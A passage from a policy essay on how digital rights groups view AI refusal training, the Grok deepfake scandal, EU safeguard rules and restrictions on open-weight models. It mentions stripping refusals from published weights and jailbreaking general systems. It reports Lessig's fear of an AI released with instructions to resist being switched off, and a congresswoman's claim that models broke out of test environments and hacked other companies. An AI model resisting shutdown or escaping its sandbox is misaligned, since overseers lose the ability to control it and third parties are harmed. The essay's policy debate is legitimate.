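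The provider would find it difficult to refuse only malicious users, because someone who wants to plant malicious software on other people's switches might ask the same question as an owner, and the provider cannot tell from the question who owns the device. The provider could demand proof of ownership, but it would then have to collect identity documents or receipts from people who want to repair their own property, and EFF's objections to age checks would apply. A developer could also train the model to distinguish requests to understand a device from requests to attack one over a network, which would spare most owners a refusal but let some malicious requests through.

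Gingerich does not mention refusals, and his organisation, the SFC, has not asked AI companies to permit reverse engineering. Given its long campaign against locked devices, the SFC would probably object to a model that refused to help with reverse engineering. If the developers he describes used a hosted model, its provider could later retrain it to refuse the same questions, whereas an open-weight model would go on answering them.

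### Sexual images on X

The case that most damages Hartford's argument arose on X, the social network that runs the chatbot Grok. In late December 2025, users began publicly asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and children to show them undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported separate estimates by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok had created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

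Advocates had warned of this in August 2025, when EPIC (2025), a US privacy group, and 13 other organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Grok's "Spicy" mode. They said that if the company ever allowed that mode for uploaded photographs, it would release "a torrent of nonconsensual deepfakes".

According to Human Rights Watch's *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools* (2026), X promised on 3 January to act against illegal content, limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January, and announced on 14 January that it would block such requests in places where the images are illegal. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of a sample of 20,000 images Grok had made on X around the new year showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%. Safeguards probably account for much of the drop, but limiting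 the feature to paying subscribers also changed who was using it, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. Grok's own app and website would still make more explicit images than X allowed.

The principle of owner control is not useful here. X owned the servers and had chosen weak safeguards, so it already had full control. The users wanted fewer refusals. The people in the photographs had the strongest claim, but they owned neither the model nor the computer and had asked for nothing. By Kuhn and Stallman's definition, a user who undresses a stranger in a photograph exercises power, not freedom, because the decision mainly affects someone else.

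Hartford's rule that users answer for what they do with a model does little to help these women either. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* complains that X blamed its users for their prompts instead of its own failed safeguards. Hartford was thinking of a person with a private copy, whereas X ran the model, offered it to millions of people and published the results under the targets' posts. Hartford himself thought that public chatbots, such as Grok, ought to refuse.

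### What the groups asked for

Digital rights and women's groups agreed that Grok had caused serious harm, but they proposed different remedies. A coalition of 28 organisations wanted Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores. The *Open Letter Signed by Coalition of 28 Organizations*, organised by the women's rights group UltraViolet, accuses the two companies of "openly profiting" from abuse. The demand relies on the same control over apps that EFF criticised when Apple removed ICEBlock. A coalition that asks companies to use this control against X will find it harder to object the next time a government asks them to use it. Removing the apps would also have left Grok's website running, where AI Forensics found the worst images.

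In *We're leaving X*, Hatfield of OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, criticized Elon Musk because he "dropped the guardrails on Grok". But Hatfield considered a government ban on the whole platform disproportionate, because millions of people use X to speak and find information. OpenMedia stopped posting on X and asked for laws that would let people take their contacts with them when they leave.

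EFF used the episode to defend an existing privacy order. CyberInsider reports that in July 2026, EFF and 14 other groups urged the FTC to reject X's request to end a 2022 settlement. Their comments, published by Check My Ads (2026), cite Grok's sexual images as evidence that the company needs more oversight. X had invoked *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court decision that EFF relied on in Anthropic's case. The groups replied that the order regulates how X handles personal data, not how it moderates content. That is consistent with EFF's wider view, but it also means that the order could not require Grok to refuse anything.

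In the United States, the law acts mainly on the people who make and share such images and on the sites that host them. Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images when victims ask. EFF and Public Knowledge had objected to it earlier, partly because it could reach encrypted messages, as Public Knowledge's *Digital Replicas, Part III* explains. Gizmodo's *FTC’s Strict Anti-Deepfake Rule Kicks In Today* (2026) describes the first person convicted under the act, an Ohio man who had used more than 120 AI platforms and models. Training one developer's models to refuse would hardly have slowed him down. Advocates can cite his case in favor of punishing users, since he was convicted, or of requiring safeguards everywhere, since he used so many platforms.

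### Europe requires safeguards

The European Union required safeguards. Its lawmakers had pressed for a ban on "nudifying" systems since the Grok affair, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. They added the ban to the AI Act in July 2026 and gave companies until 2 December to comply.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans putting a system on the market if its purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general system that lacks adequate safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification". The recitals in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list refusal training among the measures that could count as safeguards, along with filters,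 usage restrictions and ways to detect abuse. Developers can choose among these measures, but they can no longer legally sell an image model that has none of them.

Nine organisations, including Access Now, Amnesty International and ARTICLE 19, responded to the agreed text in June. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), they call the harms real and severe but fear that a broad ban will lead to over-filtering that hurts sex workers, consenting adults, sexual health information and security testing. They insist that a developer should not be liable just because someone can jailbreak, adapt or misuse a general-purpose system.

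The law gives them part of what they wanted. A developer is not at fault merely because a skilled person could substantially rebuild the model, and under the recitals, what corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the developer releases the system, including whether the release is open source. But developers must anticipate ways around the safeguards that take little technical effort, which would include many clever prompts.

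These rules are better for owners than a lock would be. According to the recitals, the ban on use does not cover lawful purposes, even when a system lacks the safeguards it should have had. On that reading, an artist who removed an image model's refusals to paint imaginary nudes would not breach the ban, but a business that used the altered model to digitally undress a real person would. But if the artist published the altered model, she might become a provider who had put an unsafe system on the market. The regulation does not address her case directly.

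### Stated positions and inferred ones

EFF has said more about model behaviour than the FSF, the SFC, the OSI or Mozilla, mostly about the role of governments. It opposes official control over what models say, says their output typically reflects developers' protected choices, and approves of training that reduces bias. It has not said whether owners should be allowed to remove refusals from models they hold, but its defence of jailbreaking phones suggests that they should.

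OpenMedia's criticism of Musk is the clearest endorsement of a developer's safeguards, though it concerned only one feature of one hosted model. EDRi and its partners accepted a narrow ban on abusive image systems but opposed liability for general ones.

The FSF, the SFC, the OSI and Mozilla do not appear to have taken a position on refusal training. The FSF would most likely accept that a free model may refuse requests, provided that its users can change it and share the result. Kooyman and Siewicz said in 2025 that a program with a built-in limitation could not be free, but they were answering a question about environmental damage, and the GNU Project's account of freedom 0 is more relevant. The OSI's definition supports the same inference. The SFC's work on locked devices gives it a reason to object to one kind of refusal, but not to refusals in general. Mozilla opposed SB 1000, but that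 dispute was about transparency features, so it is weak evidence of what Mozilla thinks a model should refuse to do.

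## Whether the weights of capable models should be published

Anyone who has a model's weights can often train away its refusals, so a developer who fears misuse has to act before releasing the weights. Many digital rights advocates want developers to publish weights and do not want governments to stop them. They argue that published code is protected speech, that attempts to restrict encryption failed, that public scrutiny makes software safer, and that a new model adds little danger beyond what people can already download. Most of these arguments come from older disputes about ordinary programs, and some apply to weights much better than others.

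### The student who wanted to publish Snuffle

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. Officials told him he would need an arms exporter's licence to publish it where foreigners could read it. He sued with EFF's support, and in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) a federal appeals panel ruled for him by two votes to one.

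The majority found that cryptographers use source code to explain their methods to one another, and that it is still expression even though a machine can run it. Under the licensing scheme, officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline, and could refuse an application without court review. The majority held that the government may not make people seek permission to speak on those terms. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a way of controlling computers, and that restricting its export therefore did not restrict an opinion.

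*AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) credits EFF's encryption litigation with helping to establish that "code is speech". The decision in that litigation, *Bernstein*, is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The majority said it was not holding that all software is expressive. The appeals court then cancelled the decision by agreeing to rehear the case before a larger panel, and the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing.

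A case about section 1201 shows that publishing code can be banned even when the code counts as speech. Film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600* for publishing DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, and EFF supported the magazine. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that the program was speech but upheld the order against publishing it. The court applied a more lenient test because the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it conveyed, and the law met that test. A law against publishing dangerous weights would also target what the weights do.

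### From source code to billions of numbers

An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, rejects the comparison with *Bernstein*. Its author argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights "function solely as machine-readable instructions". Alec Muffett, a security engineer, called this view "poppycock". In a post titled *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, he predicted that people would be printing weights on T-shirts by 2026.

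He was alluding to a protest of the 1990s, when campaigners wore shirts printed with an encryption program a few lines long. Anyone could read the shirt, type in the program and run it, so it was absurd to treat the wearer as an arms exporter. BigScience's model BLOOM, by contrast, has 176 billion weights. Printed at a thousand to a page, they would fill 176 million pages, and reading them all would not teach anyone how BLOOM works. The comparison illustrates the difference that the Lawfare article describes.

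"Solely" is too strong, because researchers do study weights, with the help of other software, to find out how models work, and some developers publish them partly for that purpose. It should not count against a model that most people who download it only want to run it, since most people who downloaded encryption programs wanted to encrypt things. But it is harder to say what the publisher of a language model's weights is communicating, because nobody chose the individual weights, whereas Bernstein chose each line of Snuffle and could explain it to another mathematician.

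A different Lawfare article bases the case for protection on the text that models produce. It argues that language models are models of expressive activity, or "pure speech", and that laws restricting them should face strict scrutiny. EFF and its allies made a similar argument for Anthropic. This argument would be strong against a law that banned models for their political opinions, but it is less convincing against a law that banned models able to take over a power station's computers, regardless of what they said about politics.

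Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* considers both arguments. Its writers disagreed about the merits of a California safety bill but agreed that the constitutional criticism of it was "quite weak".

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) takes a position that is more useful to a legislator. He thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any scheme for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. This keeps the part of *Bernstein* that applies best to weights. Whether or not weights are speech, an official with vague criteria and no deadline could block a company for political reasons. That is a realistic worry after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Published standards, deadlines and quick access to a judge would reduce the risk, and would still let the government refuse a release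 on good evidence of danger.

### What the limits on encryption did

The history of encryption controls also bears on whether restrictions work. Under the export rules of the early 1990s, American companies could generally sell only weak encryption abroad, but foreign programmers wrote strong encryption themselves. Supporters of PGP, a program for encrypting email, printed its source code in books, which the rules allowed them to export, and people overseas scanned the pages. The government also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while giving officials a way to obtain the keys. A researcher found a flaw in it in 1994, few people bought it, and the plan collapsed.

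The controls did damage even after they ended, because many web servers continued to support the weak export versions long after anybody needed them. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could force some connections to use these versions.

This record supports scepticism about secret keys and deliberate weaknesses, but it is weaker evidence about weights. One capable student could write an encryption program from a published description. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, so for a while only a few companies can do it, and a government can find them. Encryption also mainly protects its users, whereas a capable model can help its user defend a network or attack someone else's, so its widespread use is less reassuring.

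The comparison with encryption becomes much closer after publication, because weights are easy to copy and the developer cannot get them back. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips and the developer's decision to publish are plausible chokepoints, unlike the millions of computers that might hold a copy.

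Doctorow's argument about banned programs therefore applies to only some restrictions on weights. A law that stops an American company from uploading a model does not require anyone else's computer to block what its owner wants to run, but a law that forbids Americans to run a model published in China could. According to Masnick, the Trump administration had considered banning or limiting open-weight models, amid talk of "fighting" Chinese AI. Officials could order websites to remove a Chinese model and American hosting companies not to offer it, but people who already had copies could keep using them at home. To stop them, officials would need software that monitored what people ran on their own computers, which is the outcome Doctorow warned about.

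### What scrutiny can fix

Supporters of open source software have long argued that it is safer because many people can look for flaws in it. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) applies the same argument to weights. It says that researchers can examine open models, find their vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, while closed models leave society dependent on "a small number of single points of failure". Independent testers prefer downloadable models, partly because no provider can close their accounts.

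Whether scrutiny improves security depends on who suffers from the flaw. If a programmer finds a hole in Linux that lets strangers into people's computers, the maintainers publish a fix, and owners install it to keep strangers out. People running a model likewise want to fix a hidden instruction that makes it leak their passwords, or a bias that makes their company reject good job applicants, so publishing the weights can improve the copies in use.

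Suppose a researcher finds that an open model gives useful help to someone planning to poison a water supply. The developer can train and publish a safer version, but this does not change the copies people already have, and the person planning the attack has every reason to keep using the old one. Finding the problem may still help the water company strengthen its defences, and it may help developers of later models.

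The balance is harder to judge for cyberattacks. An open model that finds flaws in software will help both its developers and attackers. Developers who use the model promptly may make their programs safer. Small organisations that take months to install updates could be worse off in the meantime, even if the software eventually becomes safer for everyone.

### Marginal risk

Critics of restrictions often reply to such examples by asking what the criminal could have done without the model. They are asking about marginal risk, the danger that publishing a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing technology. A model that explains how to pick a lock may be misused, but it adds very little danger if ten videos explain the same thing.

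In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a procedure for assessing how much risk an open model adds. An analyst specifies the threat, establishes how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work, and only then looks for evidence of extra risk from the open model. The analyst also considers how easily people could defend against that extra risk, and states any assumptions. They found that there was too little research at the time to measure the extra risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

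The procedure prevents people from blaming a model for every harm in which someone used it, but it misleads if the analyst picks the wrong comparison. A criminal may already have access to an equally capable hosted model, but that model may refuse his requests, and its provider may notice him and close his account. The fair comparison is with what he could actually get from that service, not with everything its model can do. If an equally capable open model is already available, the extra risk from a second one is close to zero.

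Comparing one release at a time can also hide a large total change. Each model in a series might be only slightly better than the last, so its developer could truthfully say that it adds little. Yet the series could take the public from a system that gives a would-be attacker no real help to one that gives a great deal. Somebody therefore has to measure the total change over several years as well as the latest step. Even then, a government that waits for clear evidence may find that the dangerous model is already on thousands of computers.

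### Months behind, not years

The strength of the marginal-risk argument depends on how far open models trail closed ones, and the gap is now small. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores on 3 December that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a wider gap in the abilities that matter most to hackers.

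These figures make it hard to justify banning an American company from publishing a model no better than Kimi. Anyone can already download Kimi, so a ban would disadvantage the company and its users without keeping much from an attacker. The figures also suggest that withholding a leading model delays public access to its abilities by months, as long as somebody else keeps publishing. The delay could be much longer if the Chinese developers stopped.

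Six months can still be valuable, because the makers of an operating system could use a closed model to find and repair its worst flaws before attackers have an open model that finds the same ones. That is a reason to withhold the weights for a time, but also to give many defenders access to the hosted model. If only a few large companies can use it, everyone else will be unprepared when attackers get the open model. The gap in benchmark scores doesn't show whether enough organisations are using the time well.

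### Lessig's dissent

In 2024 Lawrence Lessig argued that developers should not make highly capable models freely available. He comes from within the digital rights movement, having founded Creative Commons and served on the boards of both the FSF and EFF. He is also a law professor at Harvard and has represented a group of OpenAI whistleblowers.

Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights* reports Lessig's concern that users can easily remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and that the developer may then be unable to do anything about it. "You basically have a bomb that you're making available for free," he said. He thought the models available at the time were unlikely to pose a significant risk, but that future ones might. Transformer adds that open-weight models had already contributed significantly to sexual deepfakes, images of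 child abuse, propaganda and scams.

He was especially worried that computer scientists do not know how to control advanced AI. Someone might release a system with instructions to protect itself against anyone who tried to switch it off, and it could then be extremely hard to regain control. This risk goes beyond misuse by criminals, because even the person who started the system might be unable to stop it.

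Lessig called the comparison with open source software "obviously fallacious", arguing that nobody proposed to protect the world from nuclear war by giving every country a bomb. He saw no inconsistency in believing in GNU/Linux and treating a more dangerous technology differently. He accepted that people can learn from published weights in an essay for *The Economist*, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar*. But he insisted on weighing that benefit against the danger of misuse, and wrote that "at some point, that risk is clearly too great."

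Others with similar sympathies reached similar conclusions. In a collection of opinions on open models from Georgetown University's CSET, David Evan Harris said that no single entity should control access to AI, but that "unsecured AI" posed a risk nobody could yet contain. The Centre for the Governance of AI thought that the risks of publishing some highly capable models that were likely to appear soon might outweigh the benefits.

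Lessig did not oppose open-source AI in general. He said it might be the only way for the developing world to get access to AI. He also named developments that might let him stop worrying, none of which he thought existed in 2024: switches built into chips that can shut down a dangerous model, safeguards that users cannot strip out of open weights, and better ways to control AI systems.

### What can be said in reply

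Lessig uses the comparison with nuclear weapons only to show that wider access does not always bring greater safety. One counterexample is enough to show that, so his argument holds despite the differences between bombs and models. The comparison is still the easiest part of his argument to attack. A bomb has one use, while the people who download a model mostly translate documents, write programs or run a business. Governments also kept nuclear weapons scarce by controlling materials that are difficult to make, whereas weights cost almost nothing to copy.

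A better reply is that he did not say where the danger becomes too great, or who should decide. Dries Buytaert, who created the publishing software Drupal, considers himself "firmly in the open-weights camp". In dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, he similarly argues that the two sides disagree less about whether open weights can create risk than about when the risk justifies a restriction, and whether restrictions would mainly give more power to the largest laboratories. If those laboratories chose the threshold, they could set it low enough to restrict their competitors' models.

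According to Buytaert, Anthropic's Dario Amodei denies wanting to ban open-weight models, calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good, and supports mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, criticized this position in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), whose headline continues, "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good."

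Masnick has identified a real difficulty. Suppose two companies train equally capable models that can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen. The company that hosts its model can pass a safety test by adding filters and monitoring its customers. The company that wants to publish its weights can't rely on either measure, since anyone could remove the filters and the company couldn't monitor how people use the model. Applying one rule to both would then permit the hosted model and forbid the open one. That may be the right result, because the two releases differ in risk, but it would favor companies that don't publish their weights.

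*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of release, with openness depending on a rigorous risk assessment. A developer might give outside researchers supervised access to the weights before deciding whether to publish them. This would preserve some scrutiny while limiting the number of copies. It would not satisfy the FSF, because only approved people could study or change the model. It would also require common standards that developers and governments have not yet adopted.

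Lessig's own remedies also pose a problem for digital rights advocates. A chip that can shut down a model against its owner's wishes is close to what Stallman called treacherous computing, and would give whoever held the key the kind of leverage that Doctorow feared. Safeguards that resist removal would affect freedom 1, because a user who can't change how a model behaves has lost much of what that freedom is for. Advocates who reject both remedies have to accept more danger from published weights or more secrecy from developers. These conclusions follow from their principles, though Lessig evidently did not think his old allegiances forced that choice on him.

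His argument was about future models, and it is stronger now than when he made it. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of one AI safety bill, said in November 2026 that companies' models had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. The incidents do not prove his case about publication, because these were not open-weight models in private hands, but they make it unreasonable to dismiss his fear about control as science fiction.

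### The arguments of 2024

Lessig joined a debate that US officials had already opened. In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights, and its telecommunications agency, NTIA, invited comments in early 2024. Public Knowledge and New America's Open Technology Institute defended openness, as did the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology. Its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict open models, that they increase competition, and that they help non-profits such as the institute. It also described the line between "open" and "closed" as somewhat arbitrary.

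In a July 2024 report, NTIA advised the government not to restrict weights at that time, but to collect and evaluate evidence about risks and be ready to act. It found that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were needed or that they would never be appropriate. Supporters of open models welcomed the advice, but NTIA's conclusion could change as models improved, because it was based on comparing open models with closed ones and with other existing technology.

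California's legislature was meanwhile considering SB 1047. In its final form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. They would also have had to be able to shut down the copies they controlled, but not other people's copies, which they had no way to shut down. They would still have had to consider what others might do by modifying the model.

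Mozilla, the open-model research group EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote to legislators in August 2024 that they expected the bill to harm open source development. Lessig and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed a letter calling for the bill to become law. EFF did not sign Mozilla's letter, so that letter is not evidence of EFF's view. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost and that smaller models used in risky settings might be as dangerous.

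People with a shared history disagreed in the two letters. Mozilla's side feared that developers would stop publishing to avoid liability. Lessig's side thought a company able to spend $100 million on a model could afford to check whether it might kill large numbers of people. Lessig's position is reasonable for small developers, because the cost threshold means they would not have trained a covered model themselves. The threshold is less reassuring for those who build on other companies' models, because they depend on a large company being willing to publish.

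### Mythos, Fable and foreign users

In June 2026 the federal government imposed a much blunter restriction, applying export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic responded by shutting the models down for everyone.

The administration said it feared that people would use Mythos-class models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic had encouraged that fear by initially describing Mythos as too dangerous for public release and giving access only to a few partners. According to the research institute LawAI, Representative Lori Trahan cited Mythos's abilities to explain her support for a federal AI safety bill.

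EFF objected within days. Noble and McSherry argued that finding software flaws was "hardly a new feat" for a language model, that competitors were closing any gap, and that the government had left similar models under a voluntary scheme. Under that scheme, the government encouraged companies to submit models for cybersecurity tests 30 days before release. Noble and McSherry also cited an open letter in which security experts warned that the controls stopped defenders from using the best models to fix flaws before attackers found them. Citing the encryption cases, they argued that restrictions on AI models raise the same free speech concerns.

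Their complaint about unequal treatment is persuasive. If several models can do the same thing, restricting only the one from a company the government is already fighting looks like punishment. Their argument from marginal risk is weaker. If competitors were still catching up, the restricted model had a temporary lead, and a restriction may do the most good during such a lead. Events since June have also made AI's effect on computer security harder to play down. In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported that the National Security Agency was urging "immediate" upgrades to cryptography after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic.

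The comparison with *Bernstein* is imperfect too. Bernstein wanted to publish his own program, whereas Anthropic was selling access to models on computers it controlled, without publishing the weights. The government's controls interfered with customers' access to a service, so EFF stressed that free expression requires access to such tools. The precedent would fit better if the government had forbidden Anthropic to publish an open model.

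EFF's Noble and McSherry accepted that the real cybersecurity risks of advanced AI "may ultimately justify limited regulations", provided the rules respond to actual danger, treat companies evenly and burden people no more than necessary. That position leaves more room for compromise than "code is speech" might suggest, although EFF also told Congress that month that it opposed requiring companies to get permission to develop and release models.

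The shutdown had ended by November, when Anthropic was offering Fable 5.2, a newer model in the same line, to the public. That release does not establish whether the administration withdrew the controls, narrowed them or approved an exemption. The episode reminded people who rely on hosted models that a government order can remove one overnight. Nobody could have removed an open-weight model from their computers in the same way, which is an advantage for a hospital in another country and a disadvantage if the model is dangerous.

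### Bills that would let officials block a release

Congress now has more systematic proposals. On 19 November three members of the House of Representatives published an outline of a forthcoming bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promised civil penalties, due process for companies, and emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stricter rules. Targeted News Service reported that the sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December.

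Hashim and colleagues compare the draft with two other bills. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block any that are dangerous.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards; the Commerce Secretary could block a release |
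| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE draft would regulate models before they are published. Evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally, and the government could require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but regret that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. At the current rate of progress, several generations of open models could appear before then.

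They describe no separate rule for open weights, but the same powers would affect open and hosted models very differently. If officials discovered a danger after release, they could issue an emergency order requiring a company to switch off a hosted model. They could order the developer of an open model to stop distributing it, but could not retrieve the copies people already had. Officials who took this difference seriously would demand more evidence of safety before an open release than before a hosted one. A liability rule could also lead developers to keep weights private even when the government had no objection, because they would be liable for copies they could not monitor or correct.

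EFF's opposition to release permits applies most directly to the MONITOR Act, which would require one for every covered model. It probably also applies to SAFE, since a company would need to meet official standards before release. This is a reading of EFF's earlier testimony, not EFF's response to these bills. If Congress adopts such a system, the due process that SAFE's sponsors promise would be important. Developers would need a decision by a fixed date and, if refused permission to publish, an explanation of which standard the model failed and a way to challenge the refusal in court. Bernstein largely lacked these protections.

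## Alliances for and against restrictions, from copy protection to open weights

Both companies and advocates will lobby over these bills, but they no longer divide into the same camps as before. In 2026 Microsoft and Intel, which had planned trusted computing, signed a public letter defending open-weight models. EFF and the FSF, which had long campaigned for users' control over their computers, did not sign it.

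### Sides in the older disputes

Court cases and agency proceedings record who supported and who opposed copy protection. EFF supported *2600* when film studios sued the magazine for publishing DeCSS, and Apple opposed EFF's request for permission to jailbreak phones. The bodies that license copy protection for discs returned in 2024 to oppose an exemption for testing AI models. The dispute over trusted computing took place mostly in articles and talks, but there too Stallman and EFF's Schoen criticised the plans of large technology companies.

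In most of these disputes, a company tried to control what people did with something it had sold them, and advocates sided with the buyers. That alliance still exists. EFF, the FSF and the SFC all signed the letter against Google's new rules for Android.

The encryption controls of the 1990s produced a different alliance. The government was restricting what programmers could publish and what companies could sell abroad, so EFF and software companies wanted the same change for different reasons. Proposals to limit open-weight models would also have a government restrict companies, which helps explain why so many companies now talk about openness.

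### The proposals against Chinese models

The industry's campaign began after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the leading American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 20 July, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese models. PPC Land summarises the measures:

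- adding Chinese AI labs to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would cut off American access unless the government granted a licence;
- issuing an official warning about the labs;
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches;
- writing new rules under the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains.

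Officials who worried about stifling innovation had blocked all four, but at least one sceptic, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had since left. One of Axios's sources claimed that leading AI labs or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months.

### An appeal to the 1980s

Nvidia organised the reply, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and the first version appeared on 24 July. The reply opens with the "early open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s, who rejected the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. The signatories argue that the United States faces a similar choice about AI. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

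The letter's history is imprecise. The phrase "open source" caught on only in 1998, and the letter does not mention the best-known campaign of the 1980s against companies' control of code, which the FSF ran. The signatories' standards also differ from the FSF's, since their description of an open-weight model fits Llama 3.1, whose licence the FSF rejected.

The signatories borrow the movement's argument about control. They want customers to be able to keep their data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid dependence on one provider. But most of their examples are organisations, and they do not object to locked phones or DRM in the letter.

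They also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The letter calls it a legitimate technique with a long tradition, but accepts that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" need a targeted legal response. It does not explain how to distinguish those efforts from legitimate distillation.

### Who signed

The first version had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. PPC Land counted 77 a few days later. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 270. OpenAI and Google were missing at first but signed within days, after their absence had become the focus of coverage, according to Masnick. The longer list also includes Intel, Amazon and Comcast, which bought the Universal film studio about a decade after the studio sued over DeCSS.

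Part of this alliance already existed. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including AMD, Dell, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. All six of these organizations are on the longer 2026 list, as are Mozilla and EleutherAI. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had also appealed to the record of open source software in their joint letter about SB 1047, published by Mozilla (2024). But the AI Alliance included CERN and several universities, while nearly everyone on the 2026 list is a business.

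EFF, the FSF, the SFC, the OSI and Creative Commons are not on the list, and neither are Anthropic and Apple. Their absence is weak evidence of disagreement, since Nvidia may not have asked them all, and EFF had objected to export controls on Anthropic's models a month earlier. EFF, the FSF and the SFC do not appear to have commented on the letter.

In the same month, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published *Openness Made All of This Possible*, which opposes restricting Americans' access to Chinese open-weight models and mentions the companies' campaign approvingly. The OSI argues that even closed models depend on open source software and published research. It expects restrictions to leave the Chinese models available everywhere else while making it harder for American security researchers to examine them. It also expects startups to pay more, because they would have to buy access from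 a few large providers.

The point about researchers is good, since an American hospital or bank may face an attacker who uses a Chinese model whether or not Americans are allowed to download it. The OSI is less convincing when it cites research that found "no evidence" that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. The lack of evidence may only mean that misuse of private copies is hard to observe. The OSI is also defending many models that fail its own definition of open source AI, so it evidently thinks partly open models are worth protecting.

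### Anthropic's reply and its critics

Dario Amodei answered the letter on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic, writing that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not address either of the dangers that worry him most. The first is that an authoritarian government could train a powerful model in secret and give it only to its army and police, which restricting American companies would not prevent. The second is that criminals might use open weights for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but these criminals are unlikely to be the legitimate American businesses that the ban would restrict.

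Amodei wants three other measures: stricter controls on selling chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but not that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He fears that a model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccinating a population would take years even if everything went well. He would settle the question by testing models before release.

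Masnick was not persuaded. Besides objecting to mandatory tests, he found it "rich" for the AI industry to treat distillation as theft after training on whatever it could find, which in Anthropic's case included a library of pirated books. He also doubted that Kimi K3's developers could have distilled it from Anthropic's Fable 5, which had been available only briefly. He argued that open models may become basic infrastructure, as Linux did, and that restricting them would lead people to build on foreign ones.

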